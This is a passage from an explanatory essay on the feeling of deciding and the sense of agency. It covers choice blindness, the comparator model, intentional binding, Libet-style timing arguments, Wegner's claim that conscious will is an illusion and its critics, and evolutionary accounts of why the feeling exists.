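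In a 1992 experiment, Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked people to move either index finger when they heard a click. A magnetic pulse to the motor area on one side of the brain made them more likely to move the finger on the opposite side, especially when they responded quickly. They still felt that they were choosing freely. Their sense of agency was partly accurate, because they had moved the finger themselves, but they were unaware that the pulse had influenced which finger they moved. Wegner and Wheatley point out that the researchers published little about how they assessed the feeling of choosing.

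### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people can also be wrong about what they chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

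People noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including trials where people later said they had suspected something raised the figure to about a quarter. In the rest, people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the swapped-in face had.

This result, which the researchers called choice blindness, is good evidence that people sometimes make up their reasons by looking at the outcome. It is weaker evidence about the feeling of deciding, because people had chosen a face before the trick, and nothing suggests they were wrong to feel that they had. Most people also have little at stake in choosing between two strangers' faces, whereas they would usually notice if a waiter brought steak instead of the fish they ordered.

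### The comparator account

In Wegner's theory, the sense of agency is an inference from clues that an observer could also use. In the main rival theory, the comparator account, it depends on a signal available only to the person moving. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the steps of the comparator account, which begin when someone moves an arm.

1. The motor areas of the brain send a command to the muscles.
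2. A copy of the command goes to an internal model, a process that has learned how the body responds to such commands.
3. The internal model predicts what the person should feel and see as the arm moves.
4. The brain compares this prediction with the signals that arrive from the arm and the eyes.
5. If the two match, the person feels that they made the movement.

One can write the comparison as a subtraction:

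*prediction error = predicted signal − actual signal*

An error near zero produces a sense of agency, and a large one makes the movement feel as if something else caused it.

The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who wondered why the world seems to stay still when we move our eyes. The image slides across the retina, but the brain can predict this movement from the command to the eye muscles and discount it. If you press gently on the side of your eyelid, the eye moves without that command, so the world appears to jump.

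The comparator is more like a petrol gauge that uses a float in the tank than one that relies on the miles driven, because it depends on the command that moved the arm. It can still be wrong if the prediction is poor or signals from the limb arrive late.

Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their movements. In 1989, Chris Frith and John Done found that patients with this symptom were worse than other patients at correcting their errors in a video game when they couldn't see the results. This would make sense if their brains were poor at predicting their movements. But Wegner and Wheatley use the same finding to support their own theory. If these patients have no clear thought of what they are doing, they have no thought that fits the movement they observe.

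*Abnormalities in the experience of self-agency in schizophrenia*, by Renes, van der Weiden and colleagues, describes earlier research that separates two kinds of inference. Patients with schizophrenia felt agency when a result matched a goal they had set themselves. Unlike healthy people, they did not feel more agency when the result matched something the experiment had subtly brought to mind. So the cue in the *I Spy* experiment may be only one of several, and a person can stop responding to it while still responding to others.

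One difficulty with the comparator account is that a perfect match produces an error of zero, and it is hard to see how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. Someone who bakes a soufflé predicts how it will taste and still enjoys it, so successful prediction does not remove the experience of the result. Another difficulty is that people sometimes conclude only afterwards that they did something, as when a man finds his keys in the fridge and realises he must have put them there.

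The comparator also does little to explain the feeling of deciding, because the person has already decided by the time the comparison can start. It can start only once a command has gone out and signals have come back from the body. At most, the comparator explains why the movement that follows a decision feels like one's own.

### Intentional binding

Because it is awkward to ask people whether they pressed a key when they obviously did, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) looked for an indirect measure in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Nine people watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a key whenever they liked. In some blocks of trials, a tone followed 250 milliseconds later, and participants reported when they had either pressed the key or heard the tone. The researchers compared these times with reports from blocks in which the key press or the tone occurred alone.

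In other blocks, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the person's hand twitch, and the tone followed. For comparison, the researchers gave a sham pulse over another part of the brain, which made a click but caused no movement.

| What came before the tone | Shift in the reported time of that event | Shift in the reported time of the tone | Interval implied by the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
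| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| Twitch caused by a magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |
| Click of a sham pulse | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 249 ms |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For the voluntary press, it is 250 − 15 − 46 = 189 milliseconds. The press and the tone seemed about 60 milliseconds closer together than they were, while the twitch and the tone seemed about 60 milliseconds further apart. Haggard and colleagues called the apparent shortening "intentional binding" and suggested that the brain links intended actions to their results to create a coherent experience of agency.

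In a second experiment with 12 people, the shift in when people heard the tone depended heavily on the delay after the press. When every tone in a block came 250 milliseconds after the press, people heard it 97 milliseconds early. When the delay was 650 milliseconds, they heard it only 11 milliseconds early. Mixing the delays at random reduced the shift at 250 milliseconds from 97 to 32 milliseconds. Binding therefore seems to need an outcome that comes soon after the action and at a predictable time. The 97-millisecond shift was also twice as large as the one in the first experiment, so the exact figures vary a lot between small groups.

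Researchers have since used binding in many studies as a measure of the sense of agency. Noel and colleagues, for instance, reported a version of binding between an intention and the movement of a paralysed hand.

### Intention or a causal link

Unlike the key press, the twitch is unintended and surprising, and people have little reason to think it causes the tone when a machine is plainly producing both. Later experiments that moved people's fingers in less startling ways, such as with a mechanical lever, often found weaker binding rather than the opposite effect that the magnetic pulse had produced.

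Marc Buehner and Gruffydd Humphreys argued in 2009 that binding depends on the belief that one event caused the other. People expect causes and effects to be close together in time. If they are unsure exactly when two events happened, that expectation could lead them to judge the events as closer together than they were. In 2012 Buehner found binding even when the cause was mechanical and nobody had intended anything.

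In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to match what people saw and when they saw it, so that the conditions differed mainly in whether the person had acted. Binding was equally strong with an intentional action and without one. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a post on the blog of Anil Seth, who worked on the study, gives intentions no special role. It attributes binding to people perceiving events as closer together whenever they take them to share a cause.

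When Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) repeated the experiment in *Intentional binding*, the equality disappeared, and binding was stronger when people acted than when they did not. FORRT's entry in an atlas of replications, *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, lists this as a failure to replicate. The dispute continues. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024) compared three kinds of triggering event within one study, to rule out explanations that earlier studies had tested separately, and found no sign that intention made a difference.

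The best defence of intentional binding comes from *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 75 published studies that used the clock. The shift in the perceived time of the action was modest and the shift for the effect was large, but both were greater when the action was more voluntary. The shift for the effect also depended on factors that have little to do with the motor system, such as the delay and whether the effect was pleasant.

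Pooling the studies does not remove the original problem, since involuntary movements in many of them may also have been less predictable. Studies of coercion offer a better-controlled comparison. In 2016, Emilie Caspar and colleagues found less binding when people acted under orders than when they chose for themselves. In both cases the person pressed a key and the key press caused the result, so a causal link alone can't explain the difference. The order could still have reduced binding by acting as a rival cause of the key press, as Wegner's third condition would suggest.

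The evidence suggests that believing in a causal link is enough to produce some binding, and that acting voluntarily usually adds to it. If so, binding alone is poor evidence that a person felt they were the agent.

### Combining prediction with inference

Wegner's theory and the comparator account are compatible if people use both kinds of information. James Moore and Haggard found some evidence of this in 2008 by varying how often a key press produced a tone. When a tone usually followed, people judged the press to have happened later, even on trials without a tone. They must have been predicting the tone, since none had sounded to influence their judgement. When a tone was less likely, they judged the press to have happened later only if the tone sounded, so the tone must have changed their judgement of a press they had already made.

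One way to combine two sources is to give more weight to the more reliable one, as people do when they judge the size of an object by both sight and touch. If the internal prediction has a typical error of *p* and the outside clues have a typical error of *c*, the best weight for the prediction is

*(1/p²) / (1/p² + 1/c²)*

Suppose that *p* is 1 and *c* is 2. The prediction then gets a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the clues get the remaining 0.2. If the prediction becomes less reliable, so that *p* rises to 3, its weight falls to about 0.3 and the clues get most of the weight.

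These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the *I Spy* experiment worked as well as it did. When two people push the same board, a student's own motor commands don't reliably predict where it will go, so the student has to rely on other clues, such as having just thought of a swan. The same word should have much less influence on someone moving the mouse alone. Researchers could test this by varying how hard the partner pushes and checking whether the timing of the word matters less as the student's control increases.

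This also limits what one can learn from the many cases in Wegner's book. Table-turning, pendulums and shared keyboards all make it hard to tell the effect of one's own movements from that of something else. If people weight their sources by reliability, inference from outside clues should have the most influence in these situations. It should have less when someone lifts a cup from a table, because that person has much better information about what their own movements are doing.

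### Brain activity before the movement

If the sense of agency came entirely from looking back at an action, brain activity before the movement should not predict that sense. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) tested this with brain-machine interfaces, which turn brain activity into movement. They first reanalysed recordings from the paralysed man whom Noel and colleagues had studied. A computer identified which of four hand movements he was trying to make and produced it.

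On some trials, the computer was programmed to produce the opposite movement, such as opening his hand when he tried to close it. He couldn't see his own hand, but he saw a virtual one, which could also make the intended or the opposite movement. After each trial, he said whether he had generated the movement. He nearly always said yes when both hands did what he intended and no when both did the opposite.

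In 210 trials the two hands did not match, so he felt one movement and saw another. His answers on these trials depended on the phase of a rhythm in the motor cortex of about eight cycles a second, meaning the point the rhythm had reached in its cycle. About a quarter of a second before the movement, the rhythm tended to be at one phase when he later said yes and at roughly the opposite phase when he said no. Neither the strength of the rhythm nor the overall firing rate made a difference. The readiness potential tended to be larger before "yes" answers, but not reliably.

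Bertoni and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in healthy people. During EEG, thirty people imagined closing a hand, watched a virtual hand close, and rated their sense of agency from 1 to 9. The phase of a similar rhythm over the SMA and the motor cortex was again related to the ratings. It was also related to the answers of another ten people, who lifted a real finger and saw a virtual one follow after a delay. When the movement started at the favourable phase, SMA activity was afterwards more closely linked with activity in other parts of the brain, including the parietal cortex.

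These results count against the idea that people base their sense of agency only on what they observe after they act. At the crucial moment, the paralysed man could not yet know whether his hand would do what he wanted. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that the rhythm helps carry the brain's prediction to the areas that compare it with sensory input. They also say it might trigger the kind of inference Wegner describes, so the finding is compatible with both theories.

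The evidence is correlational, and the most precise recordings come from one man. The phase may only have affected how closely he attended to what he felt and saw. The researchers tested this with trials in which a machine moved his hand without his intending it. In these trials, the phase was unrelated to when he thought his hand had moved, which makes a general effect on attention less likely.

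In the trials that the researchers analysed from the experiment with healthy people, the link between the brain and the virtual hand was a sham, so the hand closed regardless of what the person's brain was doing. People still reported varying degrees of agency over it, and brain activity before the movement helped to predict how much. A signal from inside the motor system can therefore contribute to a false feeling of control as well as a true one, which is a problem for the view that the sense of agency is a direct reading of control.

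### Errors in agency and errors in vision

All these experiments cause mistakes about agency by giving people misleading or insufficient information. The mistakes show that the sense of agency depends on cues, including predictions from the motor system, the timing of thoughts, what people see, and who else is around. If people simply observed their own minds causing their actions, their mistakes would be unlikely to follow such regular patterns.

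Vision depends on cues too. When a ventriloquist keeps their lips still and moves the puppet's mouth, the voice seems to come from the puppet, because people usually locate a voice partly by looking for a moving mouth. This works well with ordinary speakers because their lips move when they talk.

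## Whether an illusion follows from the evidence

Nobody concludes from a ventriloquist's act that voices never come from the mouths they seem to come from. Anyone who calls the feeling of deciding an illusion in general therefore needs an argument that goes beyond particular mistakes. Two are common. The timing argument starts from Libet's finding that the RP begins before people report wanting to move:

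1. The brain decides to act before the person is aware of deciding.
2. A cause cannot come after its effect.
3. So the conscious decision does not cause the act.

The error argument starts from the cases that Wegner collected:

1. People sometimes feel that they caused something they did not cause.
2. People sometimes cause something without feeling that they did.
3. A feeling that registered causes directly would make neither mistake.
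4. So the feeling is never a reading of what caused the act.

### From an urge to a movement

The timing argument does not establish its conclusion even if both its premises are true. In Libet's experiment, awareness came after the RP began but about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The second premise therefore shows only that awareness did not cause the brain's earlier decision. Awareness could still have helped to cause the later movement, as a burning fuse helps to cause an explosion in Mele's comparison.

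To conclude that the feeling of deciding is an illusion, one would have to show that the conscious decision is a side effect of earlier brain activity and doesn't help cause the movement. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure produces both. Libet's times are equally consistent with the decision being a side effect of this kind and with its being a step in causing the movement, like a fuse burning between the match and the explosion.

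Mele also doubts the first premise. In an interview with Big Think, he suggested that what happens 550 milliseconds before the movement might be the beginning of an urge rather than a decision. New Humanist's *bad news for free will* develops this idea by supposing that an urge to flex arises unconsciously about half a second before the movement and then helps to produce a decision. Libet would then be right that conscious will did not start the process, but few people think that conscious will produces their urges. They could still decide consciously whether to act on one.

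This shows only that Libet's participants could have decided consciously. Libet had asked them to let the urge to move appear on its own, so once it appeared they may have had nothing left to decide. But they sometimes let an urge pass and waited for another, so an urge did not always determine whether they moved.

Brass, Furstenberg and Mele (2019), in *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will*, place the decision at about W. On their view, as in other late-decision accounts, the RP is part of the process of deciding, not its result. They cite a 2017 experiment by Kang and colleagues in which people judged which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting, then reported on a clock like Libet's when they had made up their minds. If these reports mark the moment when the evidence reaches a threshold, a model fitted to the reported times should predict which answers people give, and it did.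 This is some evidence that people can tell roughly when they complete a decision. But Libet's task gives people nothing to judge, and reports that always lagged the threshold by the same amount might also have passed the test.

Brass and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment in which Ariel Furstenberg and colleagues flashed cues too briefly for people to notice. The cues made the brain start to prepare one response, which was visible in the LRP. When people were free to choose, they still made the other response on a substantial number of trials, so even preparing to use a particular hand need not amount to deciding to use it. But the result does little to support conscious control, because people were as unaware of switching as they were of the original preparation.

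Suppose Libet's participants did decide unconsciously. Mele sets out how one might draw a conclusion about free will from this. If all the decisions in these experiments are unconscious, then probably all decisions are, and if only a conscious decision can be free, then probably none are free. *Free Will and Neuroscience* examines a similar argument about every action that involves moving the body.

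The argument is weakest where it generalizes from some decisions to all of them. As Brass and colleagues point out, Libet's participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another, but someone choosing between two jobs usually has reasons to prefer one.

Brass and colleagues can't rely on this difference as heavily as some critics of Libet do, because their model uses the same sort of accumulator for both kinds of decision. The accumulator depends mainly on noise only when there is little else to go on, so they rightly conclude that noise need not settle every decision just because it settles these. But if the mechanism is the same, awareness might come at the same stage in both. Libet's method can't easily test this, because it is hard to time a decision that takes several weeks.

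### The decision to take part

Libet's participants made an earlier decision when they agreed to follow his instructions. Brass and colleagues argue that this left them with a conscious conditional intention, meaning an intention to act if or when something happens. Their example is a participant called Al, who plans to say "now!" silently to himself from time to time and to flex his wrist at once whenever he does. Psychologists call this a prepared reflex. A sprinter waiting for the starting gun is in a similar state, although Al's cue comes from his own head.

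In their model, the conditional intention sets up the process that later produces each movement by determining which signals the brain adds up and what threshold the total must cross. When the total crosses it, a proximal intention forms, which may or may not be conscious. If the model is right, a conscious intention has contributed to every movement in the experiment, even if Al notices each proximal intention too late to affect it.

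The instructions almost certainly made a difference, since people don't otherwise flex a wrist 40 times while watching a spot of light. *The performance of mind* goes further and describes the recruitment of neurons before each movement as a consciously guided process. The evidence does not support this, because a conscious decision can set up a process that then runs unguided, as when someone sets an alarm clock and falls asleep. Brass and colleagues mention an experiment in which people carried out an instruction they had received under hypnosis but could not report it afterwards. Their RP was the same whether or not they were aware of the action. So an instruction can keep influencing people who are no longer conscious of it.

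One could also apply the timing argument to the agreement itself, since brain activity must have come before that too. But much of that activity would have been part of hearing the instructions and thinking about them, which people do consciously.

Someone who thinks the feeling of deciding is an illusion can accept all this, because the feeling concerns the moment of action, and Al's agreement at the start of the session doesn't show that he consciously starts each flex. The agreement matters more to the question of how much would follow if he didn't consciously start them. In *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, Nahmias (2005) distinguishes the experience of carrying out an intention in the moment from that of being the author of what one does over a longer period. A lecturer may form no conscious intention before most of her sentences, yet she may correctly feel that the lecture is hers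 because she planned it the week before. Experiments on the last half second before a movement can't show that this feeling is wrong.

### From some errors to all

The first two premises of the error argument are true, although some of the experiments behind them show less than one might expect. In one of Wegner's experiments, people looked in a mirror and saw another person's arms where their own should have been, and they heard a command just before each movement. Nahmias points out that hearing a command that matched the movement raised people's sense of control by only about one point on a seven-point scale, and that the average stayed below 3. They felt slightly more involved in the movements but did not feel that they had made them.

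Even clear errors would not establish that the feeling of deciding is an illusion. A hologram can make people see an orange that isn't there, but real oranges cause most experiences of seeing an orange. Nahmias argues that intentions may likewise cause most of the actions that people feel they caused. The mistakes show that the feeling can arise in more than one way. Showing that it is always mistaken would require evidence that the brain processes behind conscious intentions have no influence on the processes that produce actions.

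Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, calls this possibility modular epiphenomenalism. On this view, one part of the brain interprets actions and produces the experience of willing them, but has no effect on the parts that carry them out. Nahmias thinks this is unlikely because the parts of the brain are so heavily interconnected. That is a reasonable presumption, but we can't tell what signals pass between two areas just from the fact that they are connected.

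Nahmias's 2005 article also cites more direct evidence from monkeys. Researchers trained a computer to recognise the monkeys' brain activity as they moved a joystick, and the computer then produced the movements from that activity alone. The monkeys learned that they no longer had to move the joystick. If forming an intention produces the activity that the computer used, then the processes behind an intention can cause a movement. Nahmias acknowledges that this inference assumes that monkeys have conscious intentions, or that the same would hold for people.

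Wegner replied to his critics in 2004 that a feeling informed directly by the cause of an action should always be accurate. If the feeling can be wrong, something other than the cause must produce it, and presumably does so even when the feeling is right. Otherwise the brain would need one system for true feelings, another for false ones, and a third to switch between them. Wegner thought it simpler to suppose that one system produces actions and another, which he called the authorship processing system, estimates who performed them.

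This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people know the causes of their actions infallibly. But his critics' position also requires only a single fallible system. A separate process could produce the feeling of deciding every time, and the feeling could still usually be accurate about the cause, just as a petrol gauge with its own wiring is usually accurate about the fuel level.

Wegner agreed that the authorship system is right much of the time. By 2004 he was describing the illusion as the belief that we can know how our minds caused an action just from experiencing ourselves as its cause. This is much weaker than the claim that conscious intentions do nothing.

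The authorship system must also use more than thoughts and observed actions. Nahmias cites Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them, and had no obvious competing cause, so she satisfied all three of Wegner's conditions. Yet she lacked the normal feeling of being the source of her movements. If that feeling usually depends on signals from the moving body, it is more closely tied to the action than a bystander's guess is.

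### Does consciousness add anything?

Even if researchers found that the brain processes behind conscious intentions cause movements, one could still ask whether being conscious makes any difference. Mele uses the term "philosophical epiphenomenalism" for the view that physical events cause all mental events but mental events never cause physical ones. Unlike scientific epiphenomenalism, this view allows that the physical correlates of intentions cause movements.

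The best-known argument for worrying about this is one that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed:

1. Every bodily movement has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
2. A conscious intention is not the same thing as that physical cause.
3. Movements do not usually have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
4. So the conscious intention does not cause the movement.

Someone who believes the mind is a non-physical thing will probably reject the first premise. Others reject the second and hold that a conscious intention is a brain state. The intention then causes whatever that state causes, just as water puts out a fire if H₂O does.

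A third group holds that intentions depend on brain states without being identical to them. Mele illustrates this dependence, which philosophers call supervenience, with his intention to finish a paragraph before lunch. Being in a certain physical condition is enough for him to have that intention, but a different condition might also have been enough. This group can question the third premise, because an intention and its underlying brain state are not separate in the way that two assassins are. Nahmias makes a similar comparison with genes. Few people deny that genes have effects just because DNA molecules produce those effects.

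Kim's argument doesn't depend on when anything happens. It would apply equally if people became aware of their intentions two seconds before the RP began, provided something physical was enough to cause the movement. Nahmias remarks that only a dualist, someone who thinks the mind is not physical, should be surprised when brain activity comes before awareness. Timing experiments can therefore show which brain events come first, but they can't settle whether a conscious state causes anything beyond what its basis in the brain causes.

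### What the feeling would have to get wrong

An experience is an illusion if things are not the way it represents them. According to Nahmias's 2005 article, to show this one must first establish what the experience includes and then show that this is false. One may also have to show that the experience persists after the person learns the truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after someone measures them.

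The more the feeling of deciding includes, the more there is to get wrong:

| What the feeling might include | What would make it false | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| My intention is causing this movement | Intentions have no effect on movements | Shown only for unusual cases |
| I can't be wrong about what is causing it | People make mistakes about causes | They do |
| My decision begins when I notice it | The brain starts to decide earlier | Likely if the build-up is part of deciding |
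| Nothing beforehand fixed what I would decide | Earlier events determined the decision | These experiments can't test it |
| A non-physical self is acting | The mind is physical | These experiments barely bear on it |

Nahmias doubts that the experience includes the second item. People often know, or learn from their friends, that they have been wrong about their own motives, so they probably don't experience themselves as infallible.

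On the fourth item, Fischborn reports another of Nahmias's objections, that predicting a choice from a brain scan does not establish determinism in the sense philosophers use in this debate. Determinism in that sense means that a complete description of a system at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails a complete description of it at any later time. This applies only to a closed system, and a brain is open to influences from the body and the world.

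An experience can also leave things out without being false. People don't experience the nerve signals that lead up to a decision, but they don't see molecules when one billiard ball hits another either, and few would call the sight of the collision an illusion. A person can feel no earlier cause of a decision without feeling that it had none, just as someone who looks into a dark room and sees nobody has not seen that the room is empty. These two experiences are easy to confuse in words, so it is hard to find out which one people have by asking them.

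### Asking people about their choices

In 2004, Nahmias and three colleagues asked undergraduates to think of a difficult choice after which they might say to themselves, "I could have chosen otherwise", and then asked what they had in mind. About six in ten meant that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind. Only about a third described the choice as undetermined, meaning that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything had been exactly the same at the moment of choice.

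Oisín Deery, Matthew Bedke and Shaun Nichols got a very different result in 2013. They explained determinism to participants and asked whether it was consistent with their experience of being able to choose either option. Participants tended to say it was not, whether the choice was real or imaginary, moral or not. They answered differently when asked whether determinism was consistent with merely not knowing what they would choose, so they were not simply rejecting anything to do with determinism.

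The wording of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. The 2004 question gave examples of how the situation might have been different, which could have made that answer seem more reasonable. It was also about what people mean by a sentence, which may differ from how choosing feels. In the later experiments, people had to compare an experience with a theory they had just learned. Anyone who took determinism to mean that their wishes make no difference would say it conflicts with their experience, even if they don't experience their choices as undetermined.

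It is harder still to find out whether people experience a decision as beginning when they become aware of it. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Kozuch and Nichols (2011) studied the related question of how much of their own minds people believe they can observe. One way to test this is to ask people whether Mary could be deciding right now to go to the well for water without knowing that she is deciding this. In unpublished pilot work by Clark Barrett, Shuar people in the Ecuadorian Amazon thought this was impossible, but they had no difficulty with the idea that someone else, John, might not know that Mary is deciding.

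In five survey experiments, Kozuch and Nichols found that people overestimate how much of their own minds they can observe, especially when it comes to decisions, though they do not think they can observe everything. They contrast such beliefs with experiments like one that Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter published in 1966, in which people took a placebo before a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Those who believed that the pill caused palpitations and irregular breathing tolerated four times as much shock as those who expected itching and numb feet, apparently because they blamed the pill for the effects of the shocks. Yet only 3 of the 12 people interviewed afterwards said that they had made this connection.

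If people believe that they always know when they are deciding, a decision made half a second before they became aware of it would contradict that belief. But the question about Mary may test what the word "deciding" means more than what deciding is like. Many people would also say that nobody can make a promise without knowing it. And a general belief about decisions need not be part of how any one decision feels. Nahmias notes that a false theory stops influencing people once they correct it, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

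Other surveys suggest that people readily accept causes outside the conscious mind. Mele and Thomas Nadelhoffer told 202 people about Filomena, a driver who presses the accelerator when the light turns green. About 97 per cent agreed that she pressed it intentionally, and 94 per cent that she intended to, even though the light had prompted her. In 2014, Nahmias and two colleagues described a future in which neuroscientists can predict all of a woman's decisions from her brain activity before she is aware of making them. Most people said she still acted of her own free will. This suggests that they don't think a free decision has to begin with awareness, though it doesn't establish how choosing feels to them.

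Kozuch and Nichols acknowledge that people sometimes adjust their answers to what they think the researcher wants. People who have never thought about determinism may also form an opinion only because a researcher asks for one. Asking experts instead might not help much. Kozuch and Nichols quote the philosopher Terry Horgan, who says that our reasons seem to incline us towards an action without making it inevitable. That description fits both main answers in the 2004 survey, since a reason that only inclines a person may still be one of several causes that together determine what they do.

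## Why such a feeling might have evolved

People who disagree about what the feeling of deciding includes can still ask what it is for. Some proposals try to explain the sense of agency, others try to explain conscious thought in general, and few address the last moments before a movement, which Libet studied. An account may therefore explain why a man feels guilty about a broken window without explaining why he felt himself decide to throw the ball.

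### Turn signals and authorship

In *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, Wegner (2003) asks why the thought of an act so regularly comes before the act if, as his theory holds, unconscious processes produce both. His first answer is that the thought previews the act, much as a car's turn signal previews a turn. The signal doesn't turn the car, but it helps other drivers keep out of the way. Likewise, people who know what they are about to do can warn others, excuse themselves or invite someone to join in.

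A turn signal is useful only if the car usually turns that way. Likewise, a preview of an action must accurately predict what the person will do, though it need not identify the cause. It must also come early enough for the person to tell someone. People report that W, the moment they feel the decision to move, comes a fifth of a second or less before the movement, which is too late to say anything. The turn signal comparison therefore suits distal intentions, which are about later actions, better than the feeling of deciding.

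Wegner's second answer is that previews let people feel that they willed an act, a feeling he calls an authorship emotion. It marks the act as the person's own, so that they can feel proud or guilty about it, remember it, and behave differently next time. A father who feels that he made his baby laugh will probably pull the same face again. If he thought something else had caused the laugh, he would learn nothing about his own talents. Over the years, he uses such memories to form a picture of what he can do and what sort of person he is.

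Wegner points out that people can feel pride or guilt about things they did not cause. But suppose a father pulls faces and feels proud that he made his baby laugh. If the baby was laughing at the cat all along, he would gain little by pulling faces again. The feeling helps him learn only if it is usually accurate about what he caused.

### Responsibility and regret

In *Action, agency and responsibility*, the psychologist Chris Frith (2013) looks for the feeling's benefit in social life. He begins with a 1998 experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod, which suggests that people know little about their own movements. People moved a pen across a tablet towards a target, seeing only a cursor and not their hand. The computer sometimes bent the cursor's path 10 degrees to the right, and they corrected by moving 10 degrees to the left. When asked to repeat the movement, they moved straight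 ahead, apparently unaware of the correction.

Frith argues that people are vividly aware of being in control, and that this makes them feel responsible. Following the Greek philosopher Epicurus, he divides the feeling of responsibility into two parts, "I caused this" and "I could have chosen otherwise". The second part makes regret possible, and people act to avoid regret. In an auction experiment, for example, people bid more if they knew that losers would learn the winning bid, since they didn't want to find out that they had lost by a pound. People also regret a bad choice less when a majority of their group made it, even if they voted for it themselves.

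Responsibility matters to groups because it affects whom people punish. In one kind of experiment, players can put money into a common fund. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each player does slightly better by keeping their money and still sharing the fund. Cooperation declines as more players do this, and recovers if players can pay to fine those who contribute little. But when people believed a player was only following written instructions, they neither punished nor rewarded that player.

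This last result shows that people care whether others acted freely, but Frith's argument also requires the feeling to be useful in the person acting. The auction provides closer evidence, because the prospect of regret changes the bidder's own behaviour. A benefit to the group would also not be enough for natural selection to favour the feeling, since someone who felt no responsibility could still benefit from everyone else's cooperation. But when people can be fined, someone who can foresee blame can avoid it, so the feeling may benefit the individual too.

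Frith thinks that people acquire their sense of responsibility from their culture as they grow up. If so, natural selection may have favoured only a general ability to learn such things. Among the Mopan Maya of Central America, adults and children receive the same punishment for an accident as for a deliberate act, and people seldom say "I didn't mean it". This suggests that a society can function without excusing accidents. It would be useful to know whether the Mopan also experience their actions differently.

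### Culture, communication and learning

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister has argued since 2008 that what people call free will is a set of abilities, such as self-control and planning, that evolved because humans live in cultures with rules. For example, a hungry shopper queues and pays for a sausage that a hungry dog would simply take. In 2010 Baumeister and E. J. Masicampo proposed that conscious thought helps by letting people imagine events that are not happening, such as what the shopkeeper would do if they left without paying. This is useful only if conscious thought influences behaviour, and Baumeister and his colleagues argue that it does, though often indirectly and after a delay. Their proposal explains deliberation much better than it explains the feeling of deciding to flex a wrist.

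Peter Halligan and David Oakley take nearly the opposite view. In 2017 they argued that unconscious systems produce everything people are aware of, including their decisions, and combine these into a continuous personal narrative. They held that awareness accompanies this narrative without affecting it, just as a rainbow doesn't affect the sunlight and rain that produce it. On this view, our ancestors benefited from being able to share the narrative's contents, because listeners could then predict what the speaker would do. Selection would therefore have favoured the narrative and the ability to share it, with awareness as a by-product.

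If awareness has no effects, it can't be what makes people talk about it, and they would describe the feeling of deciding in the same words even if they had never felt it. Halligan and Oakley can accept this because, on their account, the words come from the unconscious narrative, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

The philosopher Clark Glymour suggested in 2004 that people have to treat their own acts as uncaused to learn from them. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. She will find that umbrellas and rain go together, but only because dark clouds lead to both. A scientist would rule out this shared cause by choosing the umbrella days at random. People can't randomize everything they do, so Glymour thinks they presume that nothing else causes both their act and what follows it. This makes learning quick, and the presumption is right often enough, as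 when someone presses a switch and the light comes on. Glymour does not claim to explain why any of this has to be conscious.

| Proposal | What one would expect to find | Must the feeling be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Wegner: marking one's own acts | People learn less from acts that don't feel like theirs | No, it must usually be right about who acted |
| Frith: responsibility | The feeling varies with how a culture assigns blame | No |
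| Baumeister: life in a culture | Conscious thought changes behaviour, above all when rules and impulses conflict | No, and conscious choice must have effects |
| Halligan and Oakley: communication | People who can report their thoughts cooperate better | Yes, if it includes awareness causing the act |
| Glymour: learning | People treat their own acts as experiments | No, but they must overlook many causes of their acts |

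Even Halligan and Oakley attribute the feeling's benefit to communication, not to the feeling being mistaken. Wegner and Glymour both call the feeling an illusion, but neither uses that to explain why it is useful.

### When mistakes are cheap

A feeling that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having if one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. Here is an invented example. A monkey shakes a branch in a tree where other monkeys are feeding, and a fruit falls. If the monkey caused the fall but doesn't realise it, it loses future meals, at a cost of 4. If another monkey caused the fall and this one claims it, it wastes some effort on shaking branches, at a cost of 1. Let *p* be the probability that the monkey caused the fall:

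*expected cost of claiming = (1 − p) × 1*

*expected cost of not claiming = p × 4*

Claiming has the lower expected loss when 1 − *p* is less than 4*p*, or when *p* is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The monkey should therefore claim many falls that it probably did not cause.

Suppose there are 300 falls. Given the monkey's evidence, the chance that it caused a fall is 90 per cent for each of the first 100, 30 per cent for each of the next 100, and 5 per cent for each of the rest. It will then have caused about 125 of them.

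| Rule | Falls claimed | Wrong claims | Own acts missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim if *p* is above 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 35 | 150 |
| Claim if *p* is above 0.2 | 200 | 80 | 5 | 100 |

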